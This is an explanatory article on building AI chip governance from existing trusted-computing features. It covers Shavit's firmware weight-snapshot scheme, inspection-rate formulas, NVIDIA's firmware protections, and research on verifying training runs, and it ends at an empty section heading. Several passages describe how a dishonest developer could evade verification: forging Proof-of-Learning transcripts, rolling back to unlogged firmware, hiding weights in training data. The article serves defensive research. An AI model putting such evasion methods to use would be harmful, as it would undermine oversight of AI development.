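# Existing trusted-computing features as building blocks for AI chip governance

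## The claim that AI chips already contained the parts

AI chip governance is the use of computing hardware to enforce rules on artificial intelligence, or to check whether companies and states follow them. For example, a government might require developers to report every very large training run, or two rival states might agree not to train models that write cyberweapons. Enforcing either rule requires a way to tell whether a developer broke it. Hardware is a natural place to look because the largest models need thousands of specialized chips, while algorithms and data are harder to track. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gave that contrast as a reason for starting with chips.

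Between 2020 and early 2024, several groups of researchers proposed that the chips themselves should supply the evidence through trusted computing, a family of security features that makers of phones, personal computers and servers had already put into their products. These features let a machine refuse software that lacks an approved signature, or show a remote party which software it has loaded. If AI chips already had them, governments could build on the hardware in existing data centers instead of waiting for chipmakers to design new chips and data centers to replace the old ones.

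### Chips, memory and firmware

An AI chip here means a data-center accelerator, a processor for the arithmetic of large neural networks, such as NVIDIA's H100, Google's TPU or AMD's MI250. Gaming graphics cards do similar arithmetic. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) distinguished them from data-center chips by the links between chips, which carry more data per second in data-center products than in a consumer card such as the NVIDIA RTX 4090.

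Developers need the links between chips to train large neural networks. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the chips run data through the network, work out how to change each weight to improve the result, and update it, repeating this for thousands or millions of steps. A large network has too many weights for one chip, so developers split them into pieces called shards and give each chip one. The chip keeps its shard in high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory right beside the processor, and exchanges results with the other chips over the links. A run of this kind occupies hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months, and each chip holds an up-to-date piece of the model throughout.

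Each AI chip works under a host processor, the server's ordinary central processing unit (CPU), which runs the operating system and assigns work to the chip. The AI chip also has small control processors, separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic. These run low-level software called firmware, which sits beneath the driver (the program through which the operating system controls the chip) and anything the user writes. Firmware was interesting for governance because manufacturers can update it, and an update might add a new function to a chip that a customer had already bought. Adding a function later, by update or by extra hardware, is called retrofitting.

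### The size of a training run

Researchers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the individual additions and multiplications that the chips carry out. The count matters to regulators because it is a rough indicator of what the finished model can do. Shavit took the speed of an H100 as 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to 8.64 × 10^19 a day. Dividing a run's total by that figure gives its size in H100-days. He did the sum for three existing language models and for larger versions that he projected from one of them, DeepMind's Chinchilla:

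| Model | Training FLOP | H100-days | H100s needed to finish in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3,640 | 10 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 6,670 | 19 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 29,600 | 82 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.27 × 10^26 | 1.47 million | 4,030 |
| Chinchilla-10T (projected) | 1.3 × 10^28 | 150 million | 412,000 |

These figures assume that every chip runs constantly at full speed, so a real run needs more chips or more time. In theory, ten H100s could have trained GPT-3 in a year. The proposals concentrate on the largest runs because 400,000 chips are much harder to overlook than ten.

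### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, typically 256 or 384 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore give an inspector the hash of a model's weights while keeping the weights secret. If the developer later hands over the weights, the inspector can hash them and check that the two hashes match.

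A digital signature ties a message to whoever signed it. The signer keeps a private key secret, publishes a matching public key, and uses the private key to compute a signature for one particular message. Anyone who has the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, but the check doesn't show that the message is true.

Trusted computing combines these tools in a few standard ways. In secure boot, a chip checks the signature on its firmware at start-up and runs the firmware only if it was signed with an approved key. In remote attestation, the chip hashes the code it loads, signs the hashes with its own private key and sends them to a remote party, who compares them with the hashes of the expected code. Both rely on a hardware root of trust, the part of the chip that holds the keys and the first code to run. The manufacturer fixes this part at the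 factory. A trusted execution environment (TEE), sometimes called a secure enclave, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose code and data even the machine's operator cannot read or alter.

### Five proposals, 2020 to 2024

In April 2020 Miles Brundage and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a broad survey of ways in which AI developers could back their claims with evidence. It noted that secure enclaves were "only available on commodity (non-specialized) hardware", while developers were moving their work to specialized accelerators. Researchers had by then run machine learning inside enclaves on CPUs and GPUs, which the report classed as commodity hardware, but not on chips such as TPUs. The loss of speed could be small. A modest image-recognition network took 12.9 minutes for each pass through its training data inside a CPU enclave, against 12.3 minutes outside.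 Design cost was the larger concern, since every new accelerator would need its own security work, and a maker with short product generations and small batches would have few chips over which to spread the cost. The report treated security features for AI accelerators as something still to be developed, and recommended that industry and academia "work together to develop" them.

Three years later Yonadav Shavit, at Harvard, described a complete system for checking large training runs, in which firmware would now and then record a snapshot of the weights in a chip's memory for inspectors to examine later. He called the company or state that must show it kept the rules the Prover, and the government or international body that checks it the Verifier. His paper of March 2023 treats the hardware as given. Shavit wrote that he would "assume the presence of certain hardware features", and a footnote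 lists them:

- verification and attestation of firmware
- protection against rollback, so that an owner cannot reinstall an older version that lacks the new function
- the ability to sign, authenticate and encrypt messages
- firmware that can interrupt the chip's work, read its memory and run code on its main processor

He described the first three as standard components of a hardware security module, a device that guards keys. For a chip without attestation, he suggested permanently attaching it to a host CPU that has the feature and letting the CPU run the logging. He acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in customers' hands and that many of them lacked the features he needed.

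Baker's study of April 2023, which he did mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, compares the obstacles to verifying an AI treaty with those that nuclear inspectors overcame. He left open whether such a treaty would be desirable, and examined one possible way of checking it, in which states would "require and verify" built-in mechanisms on chips, such as "a tamper-evident log of chip activity". He did not claim that chips on the market kept such a log. The imaginary treaty in his appendix obliges each state to make sure that its AI chips have the required design features and a unique identifier. Baker relied chiefly on Shavit for the view that such verification is technically feasible, and added that doing it privately and efficiently would take further research and development. His paper therefore gives no independent support for the idea that the hardware was ready, though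 it does support the point that inspections of this kind have been politically acceptable before.

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers made the boldest statement in *Secure, Governable Chips*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in January 2024 in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They wrote that "much of the required functionality for on-chip governance is already widely deployed", including on "cutting-edge AI chips", and cited products from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA as evidence. In their examples, iPhones block unauthorized applications, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and many online games use a Trusted Platform Module, a small security device in a personal computer, to stop cheating. CNAS (2024) repeated these examples that December.

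The same summary qualifies the claim. It describes a design in which a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip would check that the firmware was valid and current, check for an operating licence where one applied, and block the chip if either check failed. It then says, "Current AI chips already have some components of this architecture, but not all." It estimates that leading firms could probably close the gaps with moderate effort, but that the harder work on physical security would take 18 months to 4 years. It also warns that commercial versions of these technologies do not usually defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

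Ten days after CNAS, the research organization RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and five colleagues. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, says the mechanisms "have the potential to help achieve" American goals for AI governance and covers the threats they might face and "the attack vectors that might compromise them". The subtitle includes the phrase "developing technical solutions", which suggests the mechanisms still had to be built. One of the two, offline licensing, would let a chip do a limited amount of processing before its user had to renew a licence. The other, the fixed set, would limit which other chips a given chip can communicate with. These descriptions come from a critic who regards such devices as kill switches, in the Center for Cybersecurity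 Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

CNAS and RAND wrote mainly about export controls, where the mechanism has to stop a chip from working for the wrong owner. Shavit and Baker instead needed evidence that would convince a suspicious government of what a chip had done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) kept these two purposes separate, listing Baker under arms control verification and the CNAS report under hardware-enabled mechanisms. A feature that serves one purpose may do little for the other, and the argument below concerns evidence about training runs.

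### The argument in six premises

The argument is that a verifier could check compliance with rules on large training runs using mostly features that chipmakers had already built in. Nobody set out the whole argument in one place. It depends on all of the following claims.

1. The features exist on AI chips that customers have already bought. Shavit's list shows what this means in practice, and from the H100 onward one can add a confidential-computing mode, a setting that extends the host processor's TEE to the GPU. The premise is about data-center accelerators, so an iPhone or a gaming PC can only show that the techniques work somewhere.

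2. The features show which code a chip is running. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* describes this as a common use of remote attestation. But a chip runs several layers of code, from the first instructions at start-up through the firmware to the developer's own training program, and an attestation report has to reach the layer that matters for the rule in question.

3. Knowing the code settles what somebody trained. The rules that Shavit had in mind concern the total computation behind a model, the data that went into it, the training settings, and the scores that the model reaches on tests of dangerous abilities. A verifier who holds the hash of a program has to get from there to facts of that kind.

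4. The features hold against the chip's owner. When Google checks the chips in its own data centers, the owner wants the check to work. In governance the owner is the party under suspicion, and has the chip, the tools and plenty of time. Shavit assumed a prover who gains from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant, and he wanted his system to withstand government hackers. The CNAS authors distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings and held that the necessary defenses differ among them.

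5. Both sides can trust whoever signs. Somebody has to sign the firmware and vouch for the chip's keys, and that is normally the manufacturer. Shavit raised the possibility that a chipmaker might collude with a prover and sign firmware with a hidden way to switch off the logging. A prover has the opposite worry when the chipmaker is based in a rival state: the signed update might contain something that spies on it.

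6. Enough chips can have the features in time. This depends partly on how many older chips remain in use. Shavit put the world's stock in 2022 at fewer than two million, and expected old chips to lose importance as new ones outran them. It also depends on whether a firmware update is enough or whether the function has to wait for a new design. In June 2025 *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) listed this among the questions for research: whether the processors already inside accelerators had the right capabilities, and enough security, for an update alone to put them to the new use.

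## What a verifier would have to establish about a training run

Secure boot and remote attestation give evidence about the software on a single chip, but the rules concern whole training runs. A verifier therefore needs a way to link evidence from individual chips to a run. Shavit worked this out in more detail than anyone else in the period.

### Rules and the evidence they need

The four kinds of rule that Shavit had in mind each call for different evidence.

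- **Total compute.** The verifier has to count the operations in every step of the run and be sure that the claimed first step really was the first. Otherwise a prover could report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one stopped.
- **Training data.** A rule might forbid training a language model on code that exploits security holes. Here the verifier needs the data that actually went through the network.
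- **Settings.** Developers call these hyperparameters. Shavit's example is the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs rather than from a fixed set of examples. The evidence is the training code and its configuration.
- **Test scores.** The verifier needs the finished weights so that it can run tests on them. Some tests may involve training the model a little further on a dangerous task to find out how quickly it picks the task up.

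A rule can also combine conditions on training and on test results. For instance, a government could require any model trained with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code to score below a set level on a hacking test. Shavit left open where such thresholds should lie, because nobody could yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run.

This evidence covers only runs that the verifier already knows about. The verifier also has to establish that the prover did no other large run in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore separates declared from undeclared computing. For declared work, the verifier checks that the prover made its models as it claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rule demands. For undeclared work, it checks that the declared jobs account for the use of every known data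 center, and that nobody is hiding data centers or large, scattered collections of chips. Shavit's design addresses these tasks with measures on the chip, in the data center and in the chip supply chain.

### On the chip: snapshots at random moments

The chip's job is to leave a trace of what it was training. Shavit chose the weights as the trace, since a chip in a large run always holds an up-to-date shard of them. The logging works as follows:

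1. At a random moment the firmware interrupts the chip, which briefly stops its arithmetic.
2. The firmware copies the region of memory that contains the weight shard to the host CPU, and the CPU saves the copy on the prover's own storage.
3. The firmware computes a hash of the shard. It uses the chip's main processor for this, which keeps the cost low.
4. The chip stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, it signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts, and waits for an acknowledgment before it resumes work.

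The verifier gets only the hash at this stage. An inspector can later ask the prover for the saved shard and check that it matches the hash.

The timing of each snapshot has to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could load fake weights just beforehand. Snapshots also have to be rare because all the chips in a run work in step, so the others may have to wait while one makes its copy. Shavit's calculations use an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days.

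Finding the weights in memory is harder than copying them, because training programs store them in different places. Shavit suggested that the firmware could log the region that the prover says contains the weights, along with a copy of the compiled program, so that a verifier could later check the claim against the source code. He also described a more invasive option, in which the chip would run a training program only after a server trusted by the verifier had approved and signed it. Firmware also has no simple way to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. He therefore expected to exempt some chips from logging, and his guarantee covers only the chips that the prover allows the verifier to monitor.

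### In the data center: matching a snapshot to a run

A verifier can't learn from a single shard how large the whole model was or what data went into it. But a shard contains millions or billions of numbers, which the training data and settings determine almost completely. Two different runs would practically never result in the same shard, so it works like a fingerprint of the run that produced it.

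The prover must keep a training transcript for every run, consisting of the settings, the data in the order of use, and copies of the full weights saved at intervals (checkpoints). For each snapshot that a chip logs, the prover must present a transcript that leads to it. Small runs need transcripts too, because the verifier can't tell from one shard whether it came from a large model or a small one.

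Shavit gave four reasons why a verifier can't check a training run by repeating it and comparing the final weights. Developers won't hand over their data and weights. The verifier would need as much computing power as the developer used. Tiny differences in how hardware rounds numbers make repeated runs drift apart. A dishonest prover might also construct a false transcript that ends at the right weights.

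To preserve secrecy, he proposes a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The prover first sends the verifier hashes of the transcript, and the verifier picks the parts it wants to check. Later the prover loads the files into the cluster, which hashes them to confirm that they match what the prover committed to. The cluster then starts from one checkpoint, repeats a limited number of training steps, and compares the result with the shard that the chip logged, allowing a small difference because of the drift. If everything matches, it reports only "passed". The same cluster can then inspect a random sample of the training data or run tests on the finished model.

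This limits the computation needed, but the prover still has to store the checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes, until the verifier has finished with them. The cluster also needs chips similar to the prover's, and Shavit thought it might be useful to have one cluster for each type of AI chip. He expected provers to accept an overhead of 1% of their training costs much more easily than one of 20%.

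### In the supply chain: how many chips to inspect

The verifier needs to know which chips the prover owns, because otherwise the prover could train on chips that never log anything. Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners that starts at the factory. He counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips at 14 nanometers or below, the sizes used for efficient AI chips, and thought governments could track each chip from there to its final owner.

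Inspectors then pick chips from the directory at random. For each one, they compare the serial number with the directory, read the logged hashes, and look for signs that somebody has physically tampered with the logging. They can do this at the data center, or the prover can send the chips to a neutral site. Shavit derived the number of chips they need to inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · (Tm / T)

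The symbols mean the following:

- s is the number of chips inspected in each monitoring period
- p is the probability with which the verifier wants to catch the run
- H is the size of the run in FLOP
- a is the number of FLOP that one chip can do in a day
- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the number of chips the prover owns
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day
- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days

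To finish H operations in T days, the prover needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a chip picked at random has a probability of H/(aTC) of having taken part. For an inspection to find evidence, the chip must also have taken a snapshot. If snapshots come at random with an average of f per day, a chip takes at least one in Tm days with probability 1 − e^(−f·Tm). Multiplying the two probabilities gives q, the probability that one inspection finds evidence. All s inspections in a period find nothing with probability (1 − q)^s. The run spans T/Tm periods, so the verifier needs (1 − q)^(s·T/Tm) to be at most 1 − p. Solving for s gives the formula.

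Suppose a prover with 100,000 H100s carries out a training run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, the size Shavit projected for Chinchilla-1T. The verifier wants a 90% chance of catching it, each chip takes an average of 0.1 snapshots a day, and both the run and the monitoring period last 30 days. An H100 does 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run occupies about 49,000 chips, or 49% of the stock. The probability that a chip has taken a snapshot during the run is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. The chance that a randomly chosen chip reveals the run, q, is therefore about 0.466, and the number of chips to inspect, s, is about 3.7 a month, or 45 a year. In practice, inspectors would check four chips a month, which gives them a 92% chance of catching the run.

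Shavit's table gives 60 inspections a year for this case. That figure matches the approximation log(1 − x) ≈ −x, which is accurate when x is small but not when it is nearly a half. The higher figure is still useful because it is enough however slowly the prover trains. If the prover spreads the same run over 300 days and only 4,900 chips, the exact formula gives 4.8 inspections a month, or 59 a year, and the figure levels off at about 60 if the prover stretches the run further. Shavit found that stretching a run up to a hundredfold lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, for runs that would otherwise have occupied up to a fifth of the prover's chips. He also proved that using more chips for a shorter time only helps the verifier.

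The rest of his table shows how quickly the work grows for smaller runs. A dash means the stock is too small to finish the run in 30 days.

| Run | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T (projected) | – | – | 58 |

If a rule applies to training runs above H operations, a snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove that a run exceeded the threshold, since the prover could have stopped there. The guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least 2H operations. Shavit thought this acceptable because models improve only slowly with extra compute and the verifier can set H at half the size it cares about.

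Several companies could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run, perhaps because their government told them to. To guard against this, an international verifier would have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. Shavit estimated that this would take about 232,000 inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and runs of 10^25 FLOP. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the verifier would need about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 whom the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed in 2021. The estimate depends on a complete directory of chips and on logging firmware that works on nearly every chip. The inspectors would still need a way to tell a true transcript from a false one.

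### Proof-of-Learning and forged transcripts

Shavit took the idea of checking transcripts from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). *Proof-of-Learning* aimed to let a developer prove that it had trained a model someone else stole, and to let a company check the work of outside machines that train on its behalf. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and records which data it used at each step. A verifier picks some pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeats the k steps from the earlier one, and accepts the record if each result lies within a set distance of the later one. That distance has to be larger than the drift caused by hardware and much smaller than the distance between two models trained separately.

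To save effort, Jia and colleagues had the verifier check only the largest changes in the weights during each pass through the data. They reasoned that a forged record would contain a large jump somewhere. They also argued that a forger would have to work backward from the final weights to a plausible history, which would take at least as much computation as training.

Others soon found ways to forge a record with less computation. One attack starts from invented initial weights and places fake checkpoints along a straight line to the stolen model, close enough together that the gap between neighbors is smaller than the permitted distance. The forger then alters the data so that each training step barely moves the weights, and every segment passes. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only when the verifier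 allowed long segments and a generous tolerance, and that it failed when they cut both tenfold. They then built attacks that exploited the tolerance, worked across different settings of the check, and needed a fraction of the computation of earlier attacks. The paper also showed that a forger can use the rule about the largest changes to choose which updates the verifier will check.

Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove this kind of check on a training run secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn. Researchers don't have a precise model of how hardware noise affects training, so they can't set the best tolerance. They also don't know whether somebody with the final weights could find another valid path to them with less computation than training took, though Fang and colleagues knew of no practical attack that exploited this.

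Shavit needed something stronger than Proof-of-Learning, and proposed Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A thief who forges a Proof-of-Learning has the final weights but not the real training history, and gains nothing if the forgery takes more compute than training. But a prover who broke an AI rule has the real history, and might be willing to use twice the run's compute to hide the violation. The verifier also starts from a single shard. Under Shavit's definition, the verifier's check must take at most time J, and nobody should be able to make, in less than time F, a substantially false transcript that the check reliably accepts. He left finding a provably secure and efficient method to future work, and warned that there might be "a long way to go".

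He did suggest some defenses. One is to start every run from random weights computed from a short public seed, so that a verifier can confirm that the run started from scratch. Another is to have the chip's firmware log a hash of the data and settings before training starts. At that point the prover doesn't know what weights the run will produce or when the chip will take a snapshot, so it can't prepare a false history that ends with the weights in the snapshot. A verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a prover has to commit to a transcript without knowing every test it will face.

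### Checking the training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses part of this problem with a protocol that checks which data produced a model, but not whether the training settings were as claimed. The protocol has to rule out two kinds of deception: a false dataset that would produce the same weights if actually used for training, and checkpoints that did not come from training on the claimed data.

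A verifier can guard against false datasets by requiring the prover to derive the random seed from a hash of all the training data and a 32-bit number the prover chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. If the prover later alters even one bit of the dataset, the order changes completely and no longer fits the checkpoints.

To catch invented checkpoints, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just seen than on comparable text it has never seen, and that this advantage fades as training continues. They measure the advantage as the model's average error on held-out data minus its error on a given item of training data. In an honest run, it is highest, on average, at the first checkpoint after the model has seen the item. The verifier can also use this measure to check whether a prover skipped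 some of the claimed data. Skipped items behave like held-out ones, so the verifier can estimate an upper limit on the share skipped.

They tested this mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, using 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of words) of text and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and then looked for the same pattern in published models with up to a billion weights. The tests worked well against several kinds of fraud, usually with only 1% of the data:

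- When a prover joins the start of one run to the end of another, the weights jump at the join, and the model has no memory of data from before it.
- When a prover hides the jump by inventing checkpoints in between, those checkpoints show no sign of having learned their data.
- When a prover claims more data than it used, the memory test separates honest segments from ones that skipped as little as 5%.

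Undeclared extra data is the hard case, because the verifier can't test whether a model has memorized text that the verifier doesn't have. Extra data makes the weights change more than usual between two checkpoints, and the verifier can then expose the fraud by repeating that segment of training. In the experiments this worked when the prover added 5% of data from a different source, or 50% from the same one. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that it would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. That is a serious gap for AI governance, because a prover with something to hide would want to secretly add forbidden material, such as code for cyberattacks.

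The new tests use about 1.3% of the original run's compute, plus the compute for any repeated segments. In this version the verifier also sees the data and weights, and keeping them confidential was left to later work. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist before training starts and so can't determine the seed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the same restriction. The protocol therefore helps least with one of Shavit's own examples, a limit on the share of reinforcement learning in a run.

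### What has improved since 2023

Researchers have since made progress on several of these problems, though mostly on small models and mostly to check scientific claims or outsourced work.

Verifiers no longer always need to allow for hardware noise, a tolerance that forgers exploited. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and got the same numbers down to the last bit. The training was a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Exact repetition is harder when the verifier's hardware differs from the prover's. *OVIG* (2026), another scheme for repeating segments, still allows small differences between honest results because devices and the order of additions vary.

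Sampling remains a weakness, whatever the precision. Xia and colleagues calculated that a verifier who repeats 10 randomly chosen steps out of 200 has a 5% chance of catching a single bad step, and a 41% chance of catching at least one if there are ten. They tried to improve the odds by focusing on steps with unusual error rates or unusually large changes in the weights. For two kinds of cheating with the learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights), this cut audit time by 49% and 67%. When the trainer had skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than with random sampling.

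Developers may also be able to store fewer checkpoints. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer publishes a single hash that commits it to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data. After that, a random draw decides which segments the verifier will repeat, and the trainer can delete the checkpoints for the others. Training a large language model may take only about one pass through the data, as in the GPT-2 experiment, so a developer would have to publish hashes more than once per pass to save much storage. It would also have to keep the checkpoints surrounding every snapshot that a chip had logged.

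Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, came closest to solving the problem of undeclared data. Their software records a quick-to-compute fingerprint of the weights at every training step, together with hashes of the data, and reruns randomly chosen steps. A verifier can then check whether a particular text was in the training data. On a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They rejected zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, as usually too slow for training. They also found that tests based on memorization, such as Choi and colleagues', do poorly at detecting added data.

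Liu and Sharma's practical version relies on a scrambled program on the trainer's own machine. The program holds the signing keys, and the verifier has to assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it. That assumption may be good enough for a public leaderboard of research results, but it is weak against a government with skilled hackers. A hardware root of trust could in principle replace the program.

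Another open problem, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as a subject for research, is detecting code and data designed to fool a verifier who repeats only parts of a run. For example, a dishonest prover could hide finished weights inside the training data and write a program that loads them instead of computing them. The working paper suggests that the verifier could require code with a fixed structure, with separate parts for measuring the error, working out the corrections and applying them, and could run each part in isolation.

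*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a way to move logging off the AI chip. A separate device would tap a cluster's network traffic and process it for later checks, so the two sides wouldn't need to agree on a trustworthy processor.

### What the chip has to be able to do

In Shavit's version, by contrast, everything starts with a hash that the chip itself recorded. His assumed hardware features follow from the steps above, and each one closes off a particular way to cheat or makes a particular step possible:

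| Assumed feature | Why the design needs it |
|---|---|
| Firmware verification | The prover can't replace the logging firmware with its own version |
| Firmware attestation | The chip can show at an early date that it has the logging firmware, so the prover can't wait to install it until just before an inspection |
| Protection against rollback | The prover can't go back to an older version that the chipmaker signed before logging existed |
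| Signing, authentication and encryption | A chip can send its hashes to a distant server in a form that shows which chip they came from |
| Ability to interrupt the chip | The firmware can take a snapshot at a moment the prover can't predict |
| Ability to read the chip's memory | The firmware can copy the weights |
| Ability to run code on the main processor | The chip can hash a large shard cheaply |

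The features that protect the firmware also depend on the chipmaker, which must refuse to sign any version that doesn't log. Shavit cited a precedent, NVIDIA's use of a similar firmware mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs. Elsewhere in the paper he added requirements that aren't on the list: a serial number that nobody can change, a root of trust that doesn't leak its keys and, if the chip keeps its own log, memory that only the firmware can write to.

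## Hardware roots of trust, signed firmware and secure boot

Several features on Shavit's list determine which firmware a chip will run. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, so an attacker who replaces it can spy on everything above it, even after the owner reinstalls all the other software. Chipmakers had already built defenses against such attackers, which the governance proposals would reuse.

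### Anchoring, signing, refusing and recording

One program can check another before letting it run, but no earlier program can check the first one. That first program and the keys it relies on make up the root of trust. A chip's manufacturer typically stores the program in read-only memory and burns the keys into fuses, tiny links that a current breaks permanently. Nertney (2023), in NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, names immutability and formal verification (a mathematical proof that code matches its specification) as the foundation of a root of trust. Both matter because the manufacturer can't repair the root of trust after the chip has left the factory.

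The manufacturer signs each version of the firmware once. The signature has an effect only if the chip checks it, because a chip that never checks signatures will also run unsigned firmware.

Secure boot prevents firmware from running if it fails the signature check. The root of trust checks the first piece of firmware, that piece checks the next, and so on, forming a chain of trust. According to Nertney, hardware in NVIDIA's GPUs prevents anyone from modifying the firmware between loading and the next reset. Otherwise, an attacker could alter the code after the check.

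In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next one, records it, and runs the next stage whatever the hash is. A Trusted Platform Module keeps the record as a single running value:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

Software can add to this value but can't set it to a chosen number, so a malicious component can't erase the evidence that it loaded. Someone still has to read the record and check it against what it should contain, which is done through remote attestation.

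If a prover writes its own firmware that omits logging and tries to install it on a monitored chip, a chip with secure boot will not run it, while a chip with only measured boot will run it and record an unfamiliar hash. If the prover instead installs a genuine but outdated version, which the maker signed before logging existed, secure boot accepts it because the signature is valid. Measured boot shows exactly which version it is.

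A server with AI chips has more than one chain of trust. The motherboard stores a set of certificates, often preloaded from companies such as Microsoft, Red Hat and Canonical, and its firmware checks the operating system's loader against them. The loader checks the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel checks the hardware drivers. According to Nertney, a failed check can stop the machine, though at the driver stage the system may only disable the driver. The GPU has its own chain, with NVIDIA as the signer. Neither chain checks the developer's training program, so a verifier can't use secure boot alone to determine what the chip is computing.

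### Old versions keep their valid signatures

Old firmware's signature stays valid after the maker releases a better version. If a chipmaker has signed versions 1 to 4 of a chip's firmware and adds weight snapshots in version 5, a prover who wants to train in secret can reinstall version 4, and it will still pass secure boot.

Anti-rollback protection gives the chip a minimum firmware version number, stored so that it can only increase. Fuses suit this purpose because breaking one is permanent. Once version 5 has raised the minimum to 5, the chip rejects older versions. However, a chip that has never run version 5 still has its old minimum, so a prover can keep version 4 by never updating. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the chip has raised its minimum, which is why Shavit wanted chips to attest to their firmware well before an inspection. For new chips, the problem is simpler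 to solve because the maker can set the minimum at the factory.

Ordinary security standards offer little help when a chip's owner is reluctant to cooperate. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, from the US standards agency NIST (2018), describes how to protect a computer's firmware against unauthorized changes, detect changes that occur, and recover from attacks. Under this approach, according to TechTarget, the manufacturer authenticates an update and the owner authorizes its installation. This lets a hospital test an update before relying on it, but it also gives a prover a normal way to decline an update that would make its chips log their work. A chip that recovers by loading a stored copy of its firmware must also apply the same minimum version to that copy. Otherwise, the prover could get the old firmware back by causing a failure.

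### From the V100 to the H100

NVIDIA added its protections one generation at a time. Nertney presented the sequence as a road to confidential computing:

| Data-center GPU | What NVIDIA added |
|---|---|
| V100 (Volta, 2017) | Authentication of the firmware, so that users could trust that nobody had corrupted or altered it |
| T4 (Turing, 2018) | Encryption of the firmware, so that attackers couldn't easily search it for security holes |
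| Ampere generation (from 2020) | An external root of trust, a separate microcontroller that checks whether the firmware is still valid or NVIDIA has revoked it |
| H100 (Hopper, 2022) | A root of trust on the chip itself, which checks both the firmware and a key fused into the GPU, and support for confidential computing |

The V100's firmware check may have been weaker than a public-key signature check. Nertney calls it AES authentication, and AES normally uses one secret key shared by both sides. An attacker who extracted such a key from a chip could use it to make unauthorized firmware pass the check, whereas a public key extracted from a chip can't be used to sign firmware.

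The T4's firmware encryption is a drawback for governance because it hides the code from verifiers as well as attackers. An inspector checking the firmware for a hidden off switch would have to ask NVIDIA for a readable copy.

Ampere's external controller comes closest to protecting against rollback. A chip that checks only signatures has to accept any firmware its maker ever signed, but the controller can reject firmware that NVIDIA has since withdrawn. For a verifier, this means that NVIDIA could in principle revoke every firmware version that lacks logging, provided that the controllers learned of the revocation.

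This history partly supports Shavit's warning that many chips already sold lacked the features he needed. V100s and the Ampere generation had some check on their firmware, but Nertney describes the on-chip root of trust only for Hopper. His white paper is also NVIDIA's own account, dated July 2023, when the company was offering early access to the confidential-computing software. He warned that early releases might not support everything the paper claimed.

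### How an H100 starts up

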